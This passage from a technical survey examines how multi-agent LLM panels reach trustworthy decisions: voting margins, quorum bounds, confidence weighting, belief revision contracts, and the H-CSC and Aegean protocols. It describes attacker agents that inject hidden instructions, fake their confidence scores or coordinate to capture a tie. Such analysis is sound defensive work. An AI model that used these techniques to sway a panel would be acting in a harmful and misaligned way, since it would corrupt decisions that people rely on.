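| HMMT-25 competition | GPT-5.6 Sol, no weak agents | 100% → 93% | none |

The last row had four honest agents and three attackers. Results were broadly similar on two sparser kinds of network, one random and one designed to be robust with as few links as possible.

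SAC mostly preserved the accuracy of strong agents and improved that of weak ones, but it did not reliably beat leaving the agents alone. On HMMT-25, the four honest agents out of seven all began with the right answer every time, so a majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. After six rounds of SAC, the majority was right 93% of the time. The results are also noisy because the samples are small. On the 30 commonsense questions, the strong agents' accuracy was 70% after the fifth round and above 80% after the sixth, so the final figure depends partly on when the experiment stopped.

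The attacker was also weak, because it sent a weak model's stored answer to a different question, which a receiver that solves the problem itself can easily reject. Lee and colleagues list testing only this attack as a limitation. A plausible wrong answer or agent 10's hidden instruction would be a harder test. The receiver scores all its neighbours' answers in one call, so a single injected instruction could distort every score.

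SAC has a weaker form of the network condition for trimming, called (f + 1)-robustness, which is applied without first removing any suspected agents. If it holds, the network can't split into isolated parts when each agent discards f neighbours, but agreement isn't guaranteed. A complete network of seven agents satisfies the condition for f = 3, the setting in the experiments, although n ≥ 3f + 1 would require ten.

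Lee and colleagues also claim that every answer an agent retains scores at least as high as the reliable answer it scores lowest. This seems to hold only for reliable agents. Suppose a weak agent scores its own answer 0.1, an attacker's 0.2 and every reliable answer 0.9. No neighbour scored below 0.1, so the weak agent discards none of them and reads the attacker's answer. The reliable answers' high scores should limit the harm, but the guarantee fails for weak agents, which need it most.

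### CP-WBFT and the claim of six faulty agents in seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, take the opposite approach and weight each message by the sender's confidence. Their protocol, CP-WBFT, has two versions, which differ in how they measure that confidence:

- **The prompt-level probe** asks the agent to state a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its answer.
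- **The hidden-level probe** reads the model's internal activations while it writes the answer, averages them, and passes them to a small classifier that the researchers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Each agent adopts the answer of any neighbour with higher confidence than its own. The protocol then outputs the answer with the highest average confidence, and counts supporters only to break ties. When every agent hears all the others, the adoption step alone makes the whole panel copy its most confident member. One agent can therefore override six others, whether it is a good agent among bad ones or a liar among honest ones.

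CP-WBFT stayed reliable with six of seven agents Byzantine, far above the one-third limit. With the hidden-level probe, its output was correct on every question for every network shape tested, both in mathematics and in judging whether a question is safe to answer.

This result is consistent with the bound, which rules out guaranteed agreement in the worst case, where faulty agents may do anything. If six of the seven agents lied arbitrarily, no protocol could help, because the six could behave exactly like honest agents that had read a different error log, and an outsider would have no grounds to side with the seventh. Zheng and colleagues instead measured accuracy on questions with known answers under one mild kind of fault.

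Their "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that followed the protocol. In the hidden-level tests, the honest agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B and the other six on Llama 3 8B. In the prompt-level tests, the six ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and were often right. On mathematics with a complete network, 70% of all first answers (49 of 70) were correct. The honest agent gave at most ten of those, so the Byzantine agents got at least 39 of their 60 answers right.

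The samples were also tiny, with only ten questions per task, chosen to separate the strong model from the weak one. A method that worked 75% of the time would get all ten right about 6% of the time. In the hidden-level tests, the six faulty agents ran the same model with almost no randomness, so they probably gave nearly identical answers. If so, each question mostly tested whether the classifier rated one right answer above one wrong one.

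The agents also did not always agree. When they were connected in a chain, only 43% of them (three in seven) ended with the right answer, but the final pooling step still picked it. That step requires a trusted collector to gather all the answers and confidences, so the perfect score does not mean that the agents agreed among themselves.

### Faked confidence

Lee and colleagues object that CP-WBFT relies on attackers reporting their confidence honestly. When their attacker claimed a confidence of 1.0, the strong agents' accuracy on a complete network fell from 81% to 50% on the MATH problems, from 78% to 0% on AIME 2025, and from 100% to 10% on HMMT-25. With SAC, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points on the same tasks.

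The objection applies directly to the prompt-level probe, where the agent writes its own confidence score. It doesn't apply in the same way to the hidden-level probe, because an agent can't raise that score by writing 1.0. The risk there depends on who runs the model. If each supplier hosts its own agent and reports the probe's reading, a dishonest supplier can report any score. If the team hosts every model and reads the activations itself, an attacker has to fool the classifier, which was trained on honest mistakes and may not recognise a deliberate lie.

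The hidden-level probe is also unavailable for most hosted models. The prompt-level probe did poorly even without a liar. On the safety questions, its output was correct only 20% to 40% of the time.

### Deciding in advance what may change a mind

Scores and confidence both depend on a model's judgement. Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, instead lets an agent's recorded position change only when specified evidence arrives. A contract has four parts, which the team publishes before the discussion:

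1. A list of triggers, such as "a verified log entry contradicts the claim".
2. An update rule for each trigger, saying how far the agent's probabilities move.
3. A priority order, in case several triggers fire together.
4. A fallback for rounds in which none fires.

In the default version, a program called the router stores each agent's probabilities. It checks the evidence, applies the update and records which evidence justified it. The model can write any text, but that text alone can't change its recorded favourite.

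Alqithami's worked example carries over to the rollback panel. Agent 2 starts with a probability of 0.60 that the release caused the errors and 0.40 that an outage did. Agent 10 writes that everyone already blames the outage. The message has no verified evidence, so the router applies the fallback, which mixes the probabilities with 10% of an even split:

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59

Then someone submits the regional breakdown, E2, and the router verifies it. The contract says that contradicting evidence cuts the odds by a factor of four, so the probability becomes

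0.59/(0.59 + 4 × 0.41) ≈ 0.26

Agent 2 now favours the outage, and the record shows that E2 changed its position.

The fallback never reverses an agent's preference, but it lowers the agent's confidence. One contradicting item would take an agent from 0.90 to 0.69, so it would still favour the release. After three rounds without evidence, the agent's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.79, and the same item then takes it to 0.49, which reverses its preference. Attackers could therefore make a preference easier to reverse by prolonging the discussion. Setting the mixing share to zero, which the contract allows, removes this problem.

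The contract blocks good changes along with bad ones. Alqithami applied it to GPT-4o's answers to 3,000 questions from KAIROS, a benchmark of peer pressure. Accuracy was 72.4% when the model answered alone and 69.8% after it had read its peers' messages and reflected. None of the messages carried verified evidence, so the contract restored all 697 changed answers, of which 327 had gone from right to wrong and 249 from wrong to right. This necessarily returned accuracy to 72.4%.

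One test used 200 scientific claims, retrieved passages as evidence, and a language model that labelled what each passage supported. Accuracy was 53.0% with the contract and 49.0% without it. The contract led to 20 helpful changes and 12 harmful ones, so the gain could be due to chance. A clean retrieval baseline scored 61.5%.

Demanding more evidence doesn't necessarily help either. In 400 simulated trials with 25 agents and five pieces of evidence, each with a 20% chance of being mislabelled, a contract that required three matching pieces reached 91.5% accuracy. A plain tally of the evidence, with no contract, did equally well. Requiring all five pieces to match cut accuracy to 51.1%, mostly because agents could no longer correct their first opinions. When the labels were either all right or all wrong, accuracy was 84% at every threshold, so five sources with the same flaw gave no more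 protection than one.

A contract is useful mainly because it controls what can cause a change and keeps a record of it. Verification shows that a log entry is authentic, but not that it is relevant. Agent 10 could attach E2 to an argument that E2 doesn't support, so a trigger should specify the required fact, such as "at least 80% of the errors came from one region". Code can check that condition without interpreting the agents' prose.

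### Scoring the whole debate

*Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lets agents change their minds freely but reduces the influence of the last round. A program scores every answer that appears in the debate. It adds points to an answer when an agent first gives it or keeps it. When an agent switches, the program takes points from the abandoned answer and gives a bonus to the new one. All adjustments shrink in later rounds because agents are more likely to conform by then. The program selects the answer with the highest total.

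The published weights are 20 for a first answer, 25 and 30 for a switch, and 20 for keeping an answer, all divided by two in the first revision. Suppose that agent 10's hidden instruction turns agents 1 and 2, and take the 25 as the penalty and the 30 as the bonus:

| | Roll back | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 6 × 20 = 120 | 4 × 20 = 80 |
| Agents that stay | 4 × 10 = 40 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
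| Agents that switch | −2 × 12.5 = −25 | 2 × 15 = 30 |
| Total | 135 | 150 |

"Keep" wins, as it would in a vote on the last round, whereas the locked first vote would have favored rolling back by 6 to 4. Free-MAD gives a bonus to the answer an agent switches to, on the assumption that the agent has found a better one, so when an agent obeys an injection, the bonus goes to the attacker's answer. The assumption is shaky even without attackers, because peers caused almost as many new errors as corrections in the experiment by Hao and colleagues.

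To make switches more meaningful, one version of Free-MAD warns agents that some peers may be adversarial and tells them to change their answer only if it is clearly wrong. Cui and colleagues tested both versions on eight benchmarks of mathematics, logic and knowledge. In each test, three or four agents running on a pair of models, such as Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, debated for one round.

| Debate prompt | Vote on last round | Score over all rounds |
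|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Resist conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |

The scoring added 7 to 9 percentage points and the stricter prompt only 2 to 3. Some of the gain from scoring may come from breaking ties, which are common among four agents and which a plain vote settles arbitrarily. None of the four arrangements was a vote on the agents' first answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the debate helped. On logic and knowledge questions, agents did better with the ordinary prompt than with the stricter one.

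Cui and colleagues report that Free-MAD withstood an attack that lowered the voting methods' accuracy by up to 20%. The attack stopped some agents from receiving the others' messages but didn't send them false ones. Losing contact with peers can even help an agent that was right to begin with.

### Checkable answers and open advice

These methods need different things from a question, and a known right answer is only one of them.

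| Method | What it needs | Use for an open recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | numbers on one scale | estimates and other numeric slots |
| SAC | answers that each receiver can check for itself | untested |
| CP-WBFT, hidden-level | many past answers marked right or wrong, and access to activations | poor, unless past advice has known outcomes |
| Belief revision contracts | a fixed list of options and evidence that code can verify | good, if the verdicts and triggers are clear |
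| Free-MAD | one countable answer per agent | verdicts only |

SAC is hard to extend to free-text recommendations. An agent can't check an answer to "Should we roll back?" by solving the problem independently, as it can with an equation. It could score how well each proposal fits the logs, but its own opinion would bias the scores. If agent 2 gives agents 6 and 7 a 0.3 for disagreeing with it and agent 9 a 0.7 for agreeing, it discards two honest dissenters and keeps the false 14%. Lee and colleagues recognise this danger in an overconfident agent, and they limit SAC to tasks with objectively verifiable answers.

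A belief revision contract suits the rollback panel better because the panel has only three verdicts and two logs, so the team doesn't need a full probabilistic method. Once the team has locked the first verdicts and shared E2, it can accept a change of verdict only if code confirms a fact that the contract names. Agents may also spot errors in reasoning, such as a wrong percentage, without new evidence. The contract should count a recalculation by code as evidence, or it will block those corrections.

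For tasks without a fixed list of options, such as drafting a recovery plan, Alqithami suggests adding new options only when verified evidence introduces them. Alqithami does not test this, and the theorems cover only stages in which the list stays fixed. A contract would also do little to control the wording of the plan. An agent whose recorded position never changes can still copy agent 9's 14% into its rationale, so the checks on numbers and claims have to run again on every revised text.

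## How many agents and how large a majority

Whether or not the agents revise their answers, code counts their verdicts, giving a result such as 6 to 4 for rolling back. Before the vote, the team has to decide how many agents to consult and how large a lead it will act on. Requiring a large lead protects well against a few attackers but does very little against a mistake that most of the panel shares.

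### Independent errors

The usual argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who applied probability to juries in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each of nine agents is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least five agents are, which has a probability of

Σ C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 9

If nine agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With three agents the figure is 78%, with five it is 84% and with fifteen it is 95%, so each extra agent adds less than the one before. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time, which is worse than a single agent.

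Agents that share a model, a prompt or a log don't err independently. If any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, the formula given earlier for correlated judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), also gives the effective number of independent voters. This is because averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n, but correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Nine agents are therefore equivalent to 1.8 independent voters at ρ = 0.5 and to five at ρ = 0.1.

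The effective number is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that two panels can have the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations, yet differ greatly in how often many agents fail together. In each panel below, every agent is right 70% of the time. In the last two, the correlation between any two agents is 0.5.

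| How the nine agents err | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently | 90% |
| On half the questions all nine give one agent's answer, and on the rest they err independently | 80% |
| All nine are right on 54% of the questions, and on the rest each is right 35% of the time | 62% |

The last panel does worse than a single agent. Its agents do well on easy questions, where voting isn't needed, but on hard questions most of them are usually wrong. A team that knew only its agents' accuracy and the correlation between agents could not tell which of the last two panels it had.

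### How often different models make the same mistake

Mixing models should make the agents' errors less correlated, but even models from different companies can share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on data from Hugging Face and 71 on HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On HELM, two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, have no publicly stated link but did so 99.87% of the time. Both were wrong on about 22% of all questions.

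More accurate models were also more correlated. A team that builds a panel from the best models on a leaderboard may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

These agreement rates are not the ρ in the formula, because they leave out every question that only one of the two models got wrong. Two models that are rarely wrong together can still agree every time they are. The rates also include some agreement by chance, since two models that guess among three wrong options will match a third of the time.

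*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) deals with the first problem by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs of models. With a pair at the top of that range, the second model would give the same wrong answer as the first in nearly half of the cases with an error. Four example pairs can't show what is typical, but they show that the share can vary greatly with the choice of models.

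Nearly all the models in a panel can make the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one of these questions all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Those models are now out of date, and a current panel would presumably fail on different questions.

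Engineers found the same problem in ordinary software. He and Yu cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They also cite Turkmen and colleagues, who recently found that the gains from majority voting among language models are smaller than independence would predict and eventually level off.

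Using different models doesn't help if they all read the same faulty evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a blog post, describes a 120-task follow-up by He and Yu, which found that reviewers with shared sources amounted to a single point of failure. On the rollback panel, all ten agents rely on the error log E1. If the monitoring software counted harmless retries as errors, agents from ten suppliers would all see the same false rise in errors.

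### A budget for honest mistakes

The classical bound n ≥ 3f + 1 counts only Byzantine agents as faulty. It relies on the other agents applying the rules correctly, which is reasonable for copies of a deterministic program. He and Yu extend the bound to agents that follow the protocol perfectly but judge wrongly. They call such a judgement an epistemic fault, and their model Epistemic Byzantine Fault Tolerance (EBFT).

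The model adds two numbers to f:

- **e** limits how many honest agents endorse the same wrong outcome.
- **u** limits how many honest agents fail to endorse a right one, because they reject it, abstain, time out or send something unreadable.

The team chooses the small share of cases in which each limit may fail. The model then has three conditions for a quorum of q agents.

1. q > f + e. A wrong outcome can collect at most f Byzantine votes and e honest ones, so it can't reach the quorum.
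2. 2q − n > f. Any two quorums share at least 2q − n agents. If that is more than f, they share an honest agent, which won't sign two conflicting outcomes.
3. q ≤ n − f − u. The Byzantine agents may stay silent and u honest agents may be of no use, so the remaining agents must be enough to reach the quorum.

If the release did cause the errors in the rollback case, agents 6 to 8 endorse a wrong verdict and fail to endorse the right one, so the team needs budgets of at least e = 3 and u = 3. With n = 10 and f = 2, the conditions require q to be above 5, above 6 and at most 5, so no quorum satisfies them all.

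The usual quorum of five fails the first condition, because two Byzantine agents and three mistaken ones can form it by themselves. If e and u stayed at 3, thirteen agents with a quorum of eight would satisfy all three conditions. As the first section explained, reliable broadcast and a shared deterministic program can replace the second condition. Eleven agents with a quorum of six would then be enough. Treating the three mistaken agents as Byzantine in the classical bound would require 3 × (2 + 3) + 1 = 16 agents.

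If a regional outage caused the errors instead, five honest agents are wrong. The quorum would have to be above 7 to block the wrong verdict and at most 3 to let the right one pass, which is impossible. When most honest agents are wrong, the right verdict can't win by vote count, and a threshold can at most block the wrong one.

He and Yu's main theorems cover agents that approve or reject one fixed proposal. For a panel that chooses among several verdicts, e would be the largest number of honest agents that back the same wrong verdict. He and Yu define this quantity but note that it needs its own rules for grouping and counting before the theorems apply.

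The paper's worked example uses invented figures for a panel of seven agents with f = 1. If all seven are copies of one model, e = 5 and u = 2, so no quorum works, because it must be 7 to be safe and at most 4 to be reachable. If the panel mixes models, e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of 5 works. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that mixing models would lower e this much.

Adding more copies of the model can't fix the first panel. If there is a 3% chance that something fools every copy at once, and the copies alone are enough to reach the quorum, the panel will endorse a wrong outcome at least 3% of the time.

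The team also has to estimate e and u from past questions with known answers. Under the binomial method that He and Yu suggest, the team needs at least 59 questions, none exceeding e, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of questions exceed e. Lowering 5% to 1% raises the minimum to 299, and few engineering teams have that many past releases where everyone agrees what went wrong. The estimate also describes typical questions, while an attacker who can influence which questions the panel receives will look for unusual ones. He and Yu recommend repeating the measurement every 30 days and whenever a model, prompt-related tool or source of evidence changes.

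They also prove that no rule based only on votes and signatures can guarantee a true outcome without an assumption of this kind. Ten agents could cast the same votes whether the log they read was accurate or falsified, and the rule would have to treat both cases alike. Guaranteeing a true outcome requires something beyond the votes, such as a trusted check of the log or a measured limit on shared mistakes.

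### A lead larger than the number of attackers

It is easier to guarantee that a verdict reflects the honest agents' votes than that it is true. Xu and colleagues prove that the leading verdict is also the plurality choice of the honest agents if its margin, the number of votes by which it leads the runner-up, is greater than f.

The proof is short. Let the leading verdict have h honest and b Byzantine votes, and let any other verdict have h′ and b′. If the margin is at least m, then

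(h + b) − (h′ + b′) ≥ m

Rearranging gives

h − h′ ≥ m − b + b′ ≥ m − f

because b is at most f and b′ is at least zero. If m is greater than f, then h is greater than h′, so more honest agents chose the leading verdict than any other.

A smaller margin gives no such guarantee, because all f Byzantine agents may be in the leading group. The table shows the worst case for several counts when f = 2.

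| Count (roll back, keep, need more data) | Margin | Worst case among honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1 | 1 | 3 to 4, so the runner-up was ahead |
| 6, 4, 0 | 2 | 4 to 4 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 4 to 3 |
| 7, 3, 0 | 4 | 5 to 3 |

The rollback panel's 6 to 4 therefore fails the test. The attackers voted on opposite sides, so the honest agents favour rolling back by 5 to 3, but the team can't know this. The same count would appear if both attackers had voted to roll back and the honest agents were tied. A count of 7 to 3 passes, because most of the honest agents favour rolling back however the attackers voted. When ten votes fall on only two verdicts, the margin is always even, so a margin above 2 must be at least 4.

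The proof covers only the proposals that arrive. If proposals from k honest agents are missing, those agents could all have backed the runner-up, so the margin must exceed f + k to guarantee that the winner is the plurality choice of all honest agents. If the panel proceeds with eight proposals and both missing agents are honest, even a count of 6 to 2 isn't enough.

### What a stricter rule and a larger panel buy

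Requiring a larger lead makes wrong decisions rarer but leaves more questions undecided. The next table shows the size of both effects, assuming two possible verdicts, honest agents that are each right 70% of the time, and two attackers that both vote for the wrong verdict. The honest agents err independently in every row except the last.

| Panel and required margin | Right decision | Wrong decision | No decision |
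|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, at least 1 | 55% | 19% | 25% |
| 10 agents, more than 2 | 26% | 6% | 69% |
| 20 agents, more than 2 | 72% | 2% | 26% |
| 10 agents, more than 2, honest agents always vote alike | 70% | 30% | 0% |

With ten independent agents, the stricter rule removes about two-thirds of the wrong decisions and more than half of the right ones. Doubling the panel recovers the right decisions if there are still only two attackers. If the number of attackers also doubles to four, the larger panel needs a margin above 4 and reaches a right decision only 25% of the time, about the same as the panel of ten. A team should therefore add agents only from sources it trusts at least as much as the existing ones.

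In the last row, all eight honest agents always give the same answer, so they decide every outcome. The count is 8 to 2 when they are right and 10 to 0 when they are wrong, because the attackers vote with them when they are wrong. The margin rule therefore never blocks a decision, even though 30% of the decisions are wrong. On a panel of near-identical agents, either count may reflect little more than one agent's opinion, although it looks more convincing than 6 to 4.

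### How H-CSC reaches a decision

H-CSC combines a vote count with a check on meaning. In each round, reliable broadcast first gives every honest agent the same proposals, and each of those agents then runs the same five stages. The round ends in either a commit, which finalises a joint decision, or an abort, which leaves the round without one.

1. **Prepare the proposals.** The program checks the fields of each proposal, writes them in a standard form and turns the text into an embedding.
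2. **Count the verdicts.** It picks the verdict with the most votes and computes the margin. A published order settles ties. If the leading verdict has fewer than 2f + 1 votes, five here, the program aborts.
3. **Compare meanings.** Within the leading group, it looks for a core of at least five proposals whose embeddings lie close together.
4. **Build the record.** If the program finds a core, it takes the geometric median of the core's embeddings and rounds it to a fixed grid. It then computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the rounded vector, the verdict, the round number and the settings. This is a semantic commit. If there is no core but the margin is at least 1, the program makes a digest of the verdict and the vote counts instead, which is a verdict commit. Otherwise it aborts.
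5. **Collect signatures.** At least five different agents from the core, or from the leading group in a verdict commit, must sign the digest. Their signatures form the certificate. Without enough signatures the program aborts.

On the rollback panel, the six proposals to roll back pass stage 2. Stage 3 then checks whether five of them are similar, and agent 9's is likely to count as similar because embeddings are poor at detecting a changed number. If only four are close together, the margin of 2 still allows a verdict commit. H-CSC therefore commits to rolling back either way, but without a guarantee that the honest agents preferred it.

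Xu and colleagues ran the protocol on 50 climate claims, with ten GPT-4o-mini agents, two of them attackers, on each claim. They tested static attackers, which write their proposals without seeing the honest ones, and rushing attackers, which read the honest proposals first. With static attackers, 37 rounds ended in a semantic commit, eight in a verdict commit and five in an abort. With rushing attackers, 36 ended in a semantic commit, ten in a verdict commit and four in an abort.

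The verdict commit is a fallback for rounds in which the agents agree on a verdict but explain it differently. An earlier, stricter design required similar meaning across the whole panel and had no such fallback. H-CSC's commit rate was 36 percentage points higher than that design's with static attackers and 44 points higher with rushing ones.

### How two attackers captured a tie

The failure described in the first section, in which two attackers turned an honest majority of 5 to 3 into a tie, happened because stages 3 and 4 had different margin requirements. The protocol required a margin of at least 1 for a verdict commit but none for a semantic commit, and it tried the semantic commit first.

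The published order favoured a group of three honest agents and both attackers, which exactly met the quorum of five. Their proposals were close enough in meaning to form a core, so the program used the stricter kind of commit. That kind had a weaker check on votes and did not test the margin, so the program certified the group's verdict even though the margin was zero.

It would have taken three attackers to outvote the five honest agents, but only two to force a tie. Xu and colleagues found this attack while auditing their own results. They hadn't designed it, but an attacker that had read the specification could attempt it on purpose.

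The fix is four lines of code that apply the minimum margin to semantic commits too. A tie then causes an abort, so the published order no longer affects the outcome. Xu and colleagues measured how often the protocol committed on the same 50 tasks under several minimum margins.

| Minimum margin | Rounds committed, static attackers | Rounds committed, rushing attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 90% | 92% |
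| 1 (recommended) | 88% | 92% |
| 2 | 86% | 84% |
| 3 (f + 1) | 72% | 64% |

In the original row, the minimum margin of 0 applies only to semantic commits, since verdict commits already needed a margin of 1. The captured tie in that row was the only commit in any of these settings that contradicted the honest plurality.

Xu and colleagues recommend a minimum of 1, which prevents one commit out of 50, the bad one. Raising the minimum from 1 to 3 prevents another eight commits with static attackers and 14 with rushing ones. All 22 matched the honest plurality, so the stronger guarantee brought no visible benefit on this benchmark.

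The benchmark was a fairly easy test of the weaker rule, though. The honest agents were unanimous on 40% of the tasks, where two attackers can't change the outcome. The attack software told each attacker to avoid the honest plurality, rather than telling them all to back its strongest rival. Zero failures in 50 rounds is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.8%.

A minimum margin of 1 doesn't stop attackers that coordinate. Suppose four honest agents vote to roll back, three to keep and one for more data. If both attackers vote to keep, keeping wins 5 to 4, with one vote for more data. That meets the quorum and the minimum margin, so the repaired protocol can still commit to a verdict that fewer honest agents chose. With f = 2, a minimum of 2 prevents this but still allows a commit when the honest agents are tied, and a minimum of 3 prevents both. A minimum of 1 suits decisions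 that are easy to reverse, but 3 is better when acting on the wrong verdict would do more harm than leaving the question unanswered.

### Why checking meaning adds no decisions

Xu and colleagues prove that similar reasons can't make up for a narrow vote under H-CSC's check. For example, a panel using this check can't safely commit at 6 to 4, even if all six agents in the majority give the same explanation.

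A semantic commit can guarantee that its verdict is the honest plurality if the core is large enough, with more than (n + f)/2 members. For the panel of ten, this means at least seven. Their containment lemma states that any round with such a core also has a margin greater than f. The proof has three steps:

1. Every member of the core has the leading verdict, so that verdict has more than (n + f)/2 votes.
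2. All other verdicts together have fewer than n − (n + f)/2 votes, which equals (n − f)/2.
3. The margin is therefore greater than (n + f)/2 − (n − f)/2, which equals f.

If seven of ten agents give similar reasons for rolling back, at most three can support anything else, so the margin is at least four. Simply counting the verdicts would have allowed the commit.

At this level of guarantee, the check on meaning accepts some of the rounds that counting accepts, and no others. A count of 7 to 3 passes the margin test even if the seven agents give unrelated reasons. A count of 6 to 3 to 1 also passes, although six agents can't form a core of seven.

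Xu and colleagues confirmed this on their 50 tasks. Their version of H-CSC required a core of at least seven for semantic commits and a margin above 2 for verdict commits. They compared it with a plain vote count that also required a margin above 2. Both methods committed on the same 36 tasks with static attackers and the same 32 with rushing attackers. Semantic commits alone covered only 17 and 14 tasks, respectively. Reviewers of an earlier version had asked for a larger experiment to find a difference between the two methods, but the lemma shows that no experiment could find one on this point.

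A large core guarantees that more than half of the honest agents hold the verdict, which is slightly stronger than guaranteeing a margin above f. Counting votes can guarantee this too. If eight of ten agents are honest, any seven votes include at least five from honest agents, whatever reasons they give.

The lemma doesn't cover weaker guarantees, where the two methods could differ. In the original configuration they differed on one task out of 100 (50 with each kind of attacker). That task was the captured tie, where the check on meaning made the result worse. A semantic commit adds a record of roughly what the agents meant, which may help someone audit the decision later.

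### Close agreement is a poor sign of correctness

A verdict might still be more likely to be right when agents give similar reasons. Xu and colleagues tested this by using features of each round to predict whether its verdict was valid. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Feature | Static | Rushing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the core's centre to its farthest member | 0.422 | 0.395 |
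| Largest distance between two members of the core | 0.326 | 0.391 |
| Margin | 0.730 | 0.630 |

Both measures of how tightly the reasons clustered did worse than chance. The margin, which needs no embedding, had some predictive value, but its score of 0.630 is weak.

It isn't clear what these scores predict. The paper describes a valid verdict here as one that matches the honest plurality, but only one commit failed that test with static attackers and none did with rushing ones. An AUROC can't be computed without both valid and invalid cases. The scores may instead use the benchmark's labels, or include rounds that ended in an abort.

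The results are similar when commits are compared with the benchmark's labels. With static attackers, ten of the 37 semantic commits contradicted the label, compared with one of the eight verdict commits. Eight is too few for a firm comparison, and the two kinds of commit cover different tasks, since a verdict commit happens only when the check on meaning fails. The label also differed from the honest plurality on 14 of the 50 tasks.

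Shared mistakes are one plausible reason why close agreement is so uninformative. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and copies of one model that misread the same passage tend to describe it in similar words. If the six agents that favour rolling back all give the same explanation, the engineers shouldn't treat that as a substitute for a seventh vote. Six agents that reached the verdict from different evidence would be more reassuring, although H-CSC's check on meaning would be less likely to accept them.

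## Stopping, refusing to decide and keeping a record

If agents can revise their answers, the team needs a rule for when to stop. Many systems run a fixed number of rounds, which wastes model calls on easy questions and can stop too early on hard ones. Others stop at the first majority, but a majority in one round can disappear in the next.

### Waiting for a majority to last

In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose Aegean, a protocol that releases an answer once at least α agents give it, or an equivalent answer, in each of β consecutive rounds. With three agents, they use α = 2 and β = 2. Their example is a mathematical problem with a numerical answer.

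1. The agents answer 17, 17 and 13. Two agents back 17, so its count starts at one round.
2. After reading the others' reasoning, the first agent finds a mistake in its own. The answers are now 13, 17 and 13, so the lead passes to 13 and the count restarts at one.
3. Two agents still back 13. It has now led for two rounds, and Aegean releases it.

A system that stopped at the first majority would have released 17.

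Aegean also saves time by cancelling agents once their answers can no longer affect the result. Ruan and colleagues compared it with a system that waits for every agent in every round. With GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Aegean was 2.7 to 6.2 times faster on four benchmarks. The paper's largest speed-up was 20 times, with locally run models under heavy load and a baseline that allows six rounds, so queueing probably accounts for much of it. Aegean's accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower than the baseline's. On the hardest benchmark, problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, Aegean got 47% right, the baseline 49.5% and the best single model 18%.

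Requiring a second round of agreement raised accuracy on school mathematics from 85% (β = 1) to about 98% (β = 2). Longer waits added time but did not improve accuracy. With five agents on the Olympiad problems, accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or five matching answers were required.

Ruan and colleagues prove that answers never get worse from one release to the next, assuming that an agent that reads several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own test contradicts this assumption. After Llama 3.1-8B read DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems from a mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 3% to 54%, which was still below DeepSeek-R1's 70%.

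The protocol also tolerates agents that crash, but not Byzantine agents, which may lie. A Byzantine agent can repeat a false answer for as many rounds as β requires. It can also stall the panel. For example, if α is 5 and four honest agents back a verdict, a Byzantine agent that joins them every other round keeps resetting the count. A limit on the number of rounds, five by default in Aegean, ends the stall.

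For the rollback panel, α can be the quorum of five and β can be 2, with code checking that verdict labels match exactly. The locked first vote counts as the first round, so one revision can be enough. The panel uses this rule only to decide when to stop and still needs the margin to decide whether the result is valid, because agents that share a mistake can repeat it indefinitely.

### Four possible endings

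Once revision stops, the panel can commit to a verdict together with its reasons, commit to the verdict alone, abort with a stated reason, or escalate the question to a person. H-CSC allows the first three. It relies on similar embeddings to commit to a verdict together with its reasons, but a team should also require that the reasons are compatible with one another and have passed the checks against the evidence.

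An abort is more useful if its reason helps the reader decide what to do next. Xu and Ounis use a closed list of reasons. The table adds four more that a working panel is likely to need.

| Reason for the abort | Example with ten agents | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Too few proposals (added) | three agents time out | retry them once, then escalate |
| No verdict reaches the quorum | votes split 4, 4 and 2 | check that the question and options are clear, then ask again |
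| Margin too small | 6 to 4 | get evidence on the point that divides the two sides, then run one more round |
| Reasons too far apart, and margin too small for a verdict alone | a 5 to 5 tie with unrelated reasons | have a person list the points in dispute |
| Combining the embeddings fails | a numerical error | repair the software and rerun it on the stored proposals |
| Too few signatures | four agents sign | look for crashes or mismatched software versions |
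| Evidence conflicts (added) | two logs give different error rates | correct the source before asking again |
| Evidence missing (added) | "need more data" wins | fetch the data that the agents named |
| Round or time limit reached (added) | the count keeps changing | escalate with every count so far |

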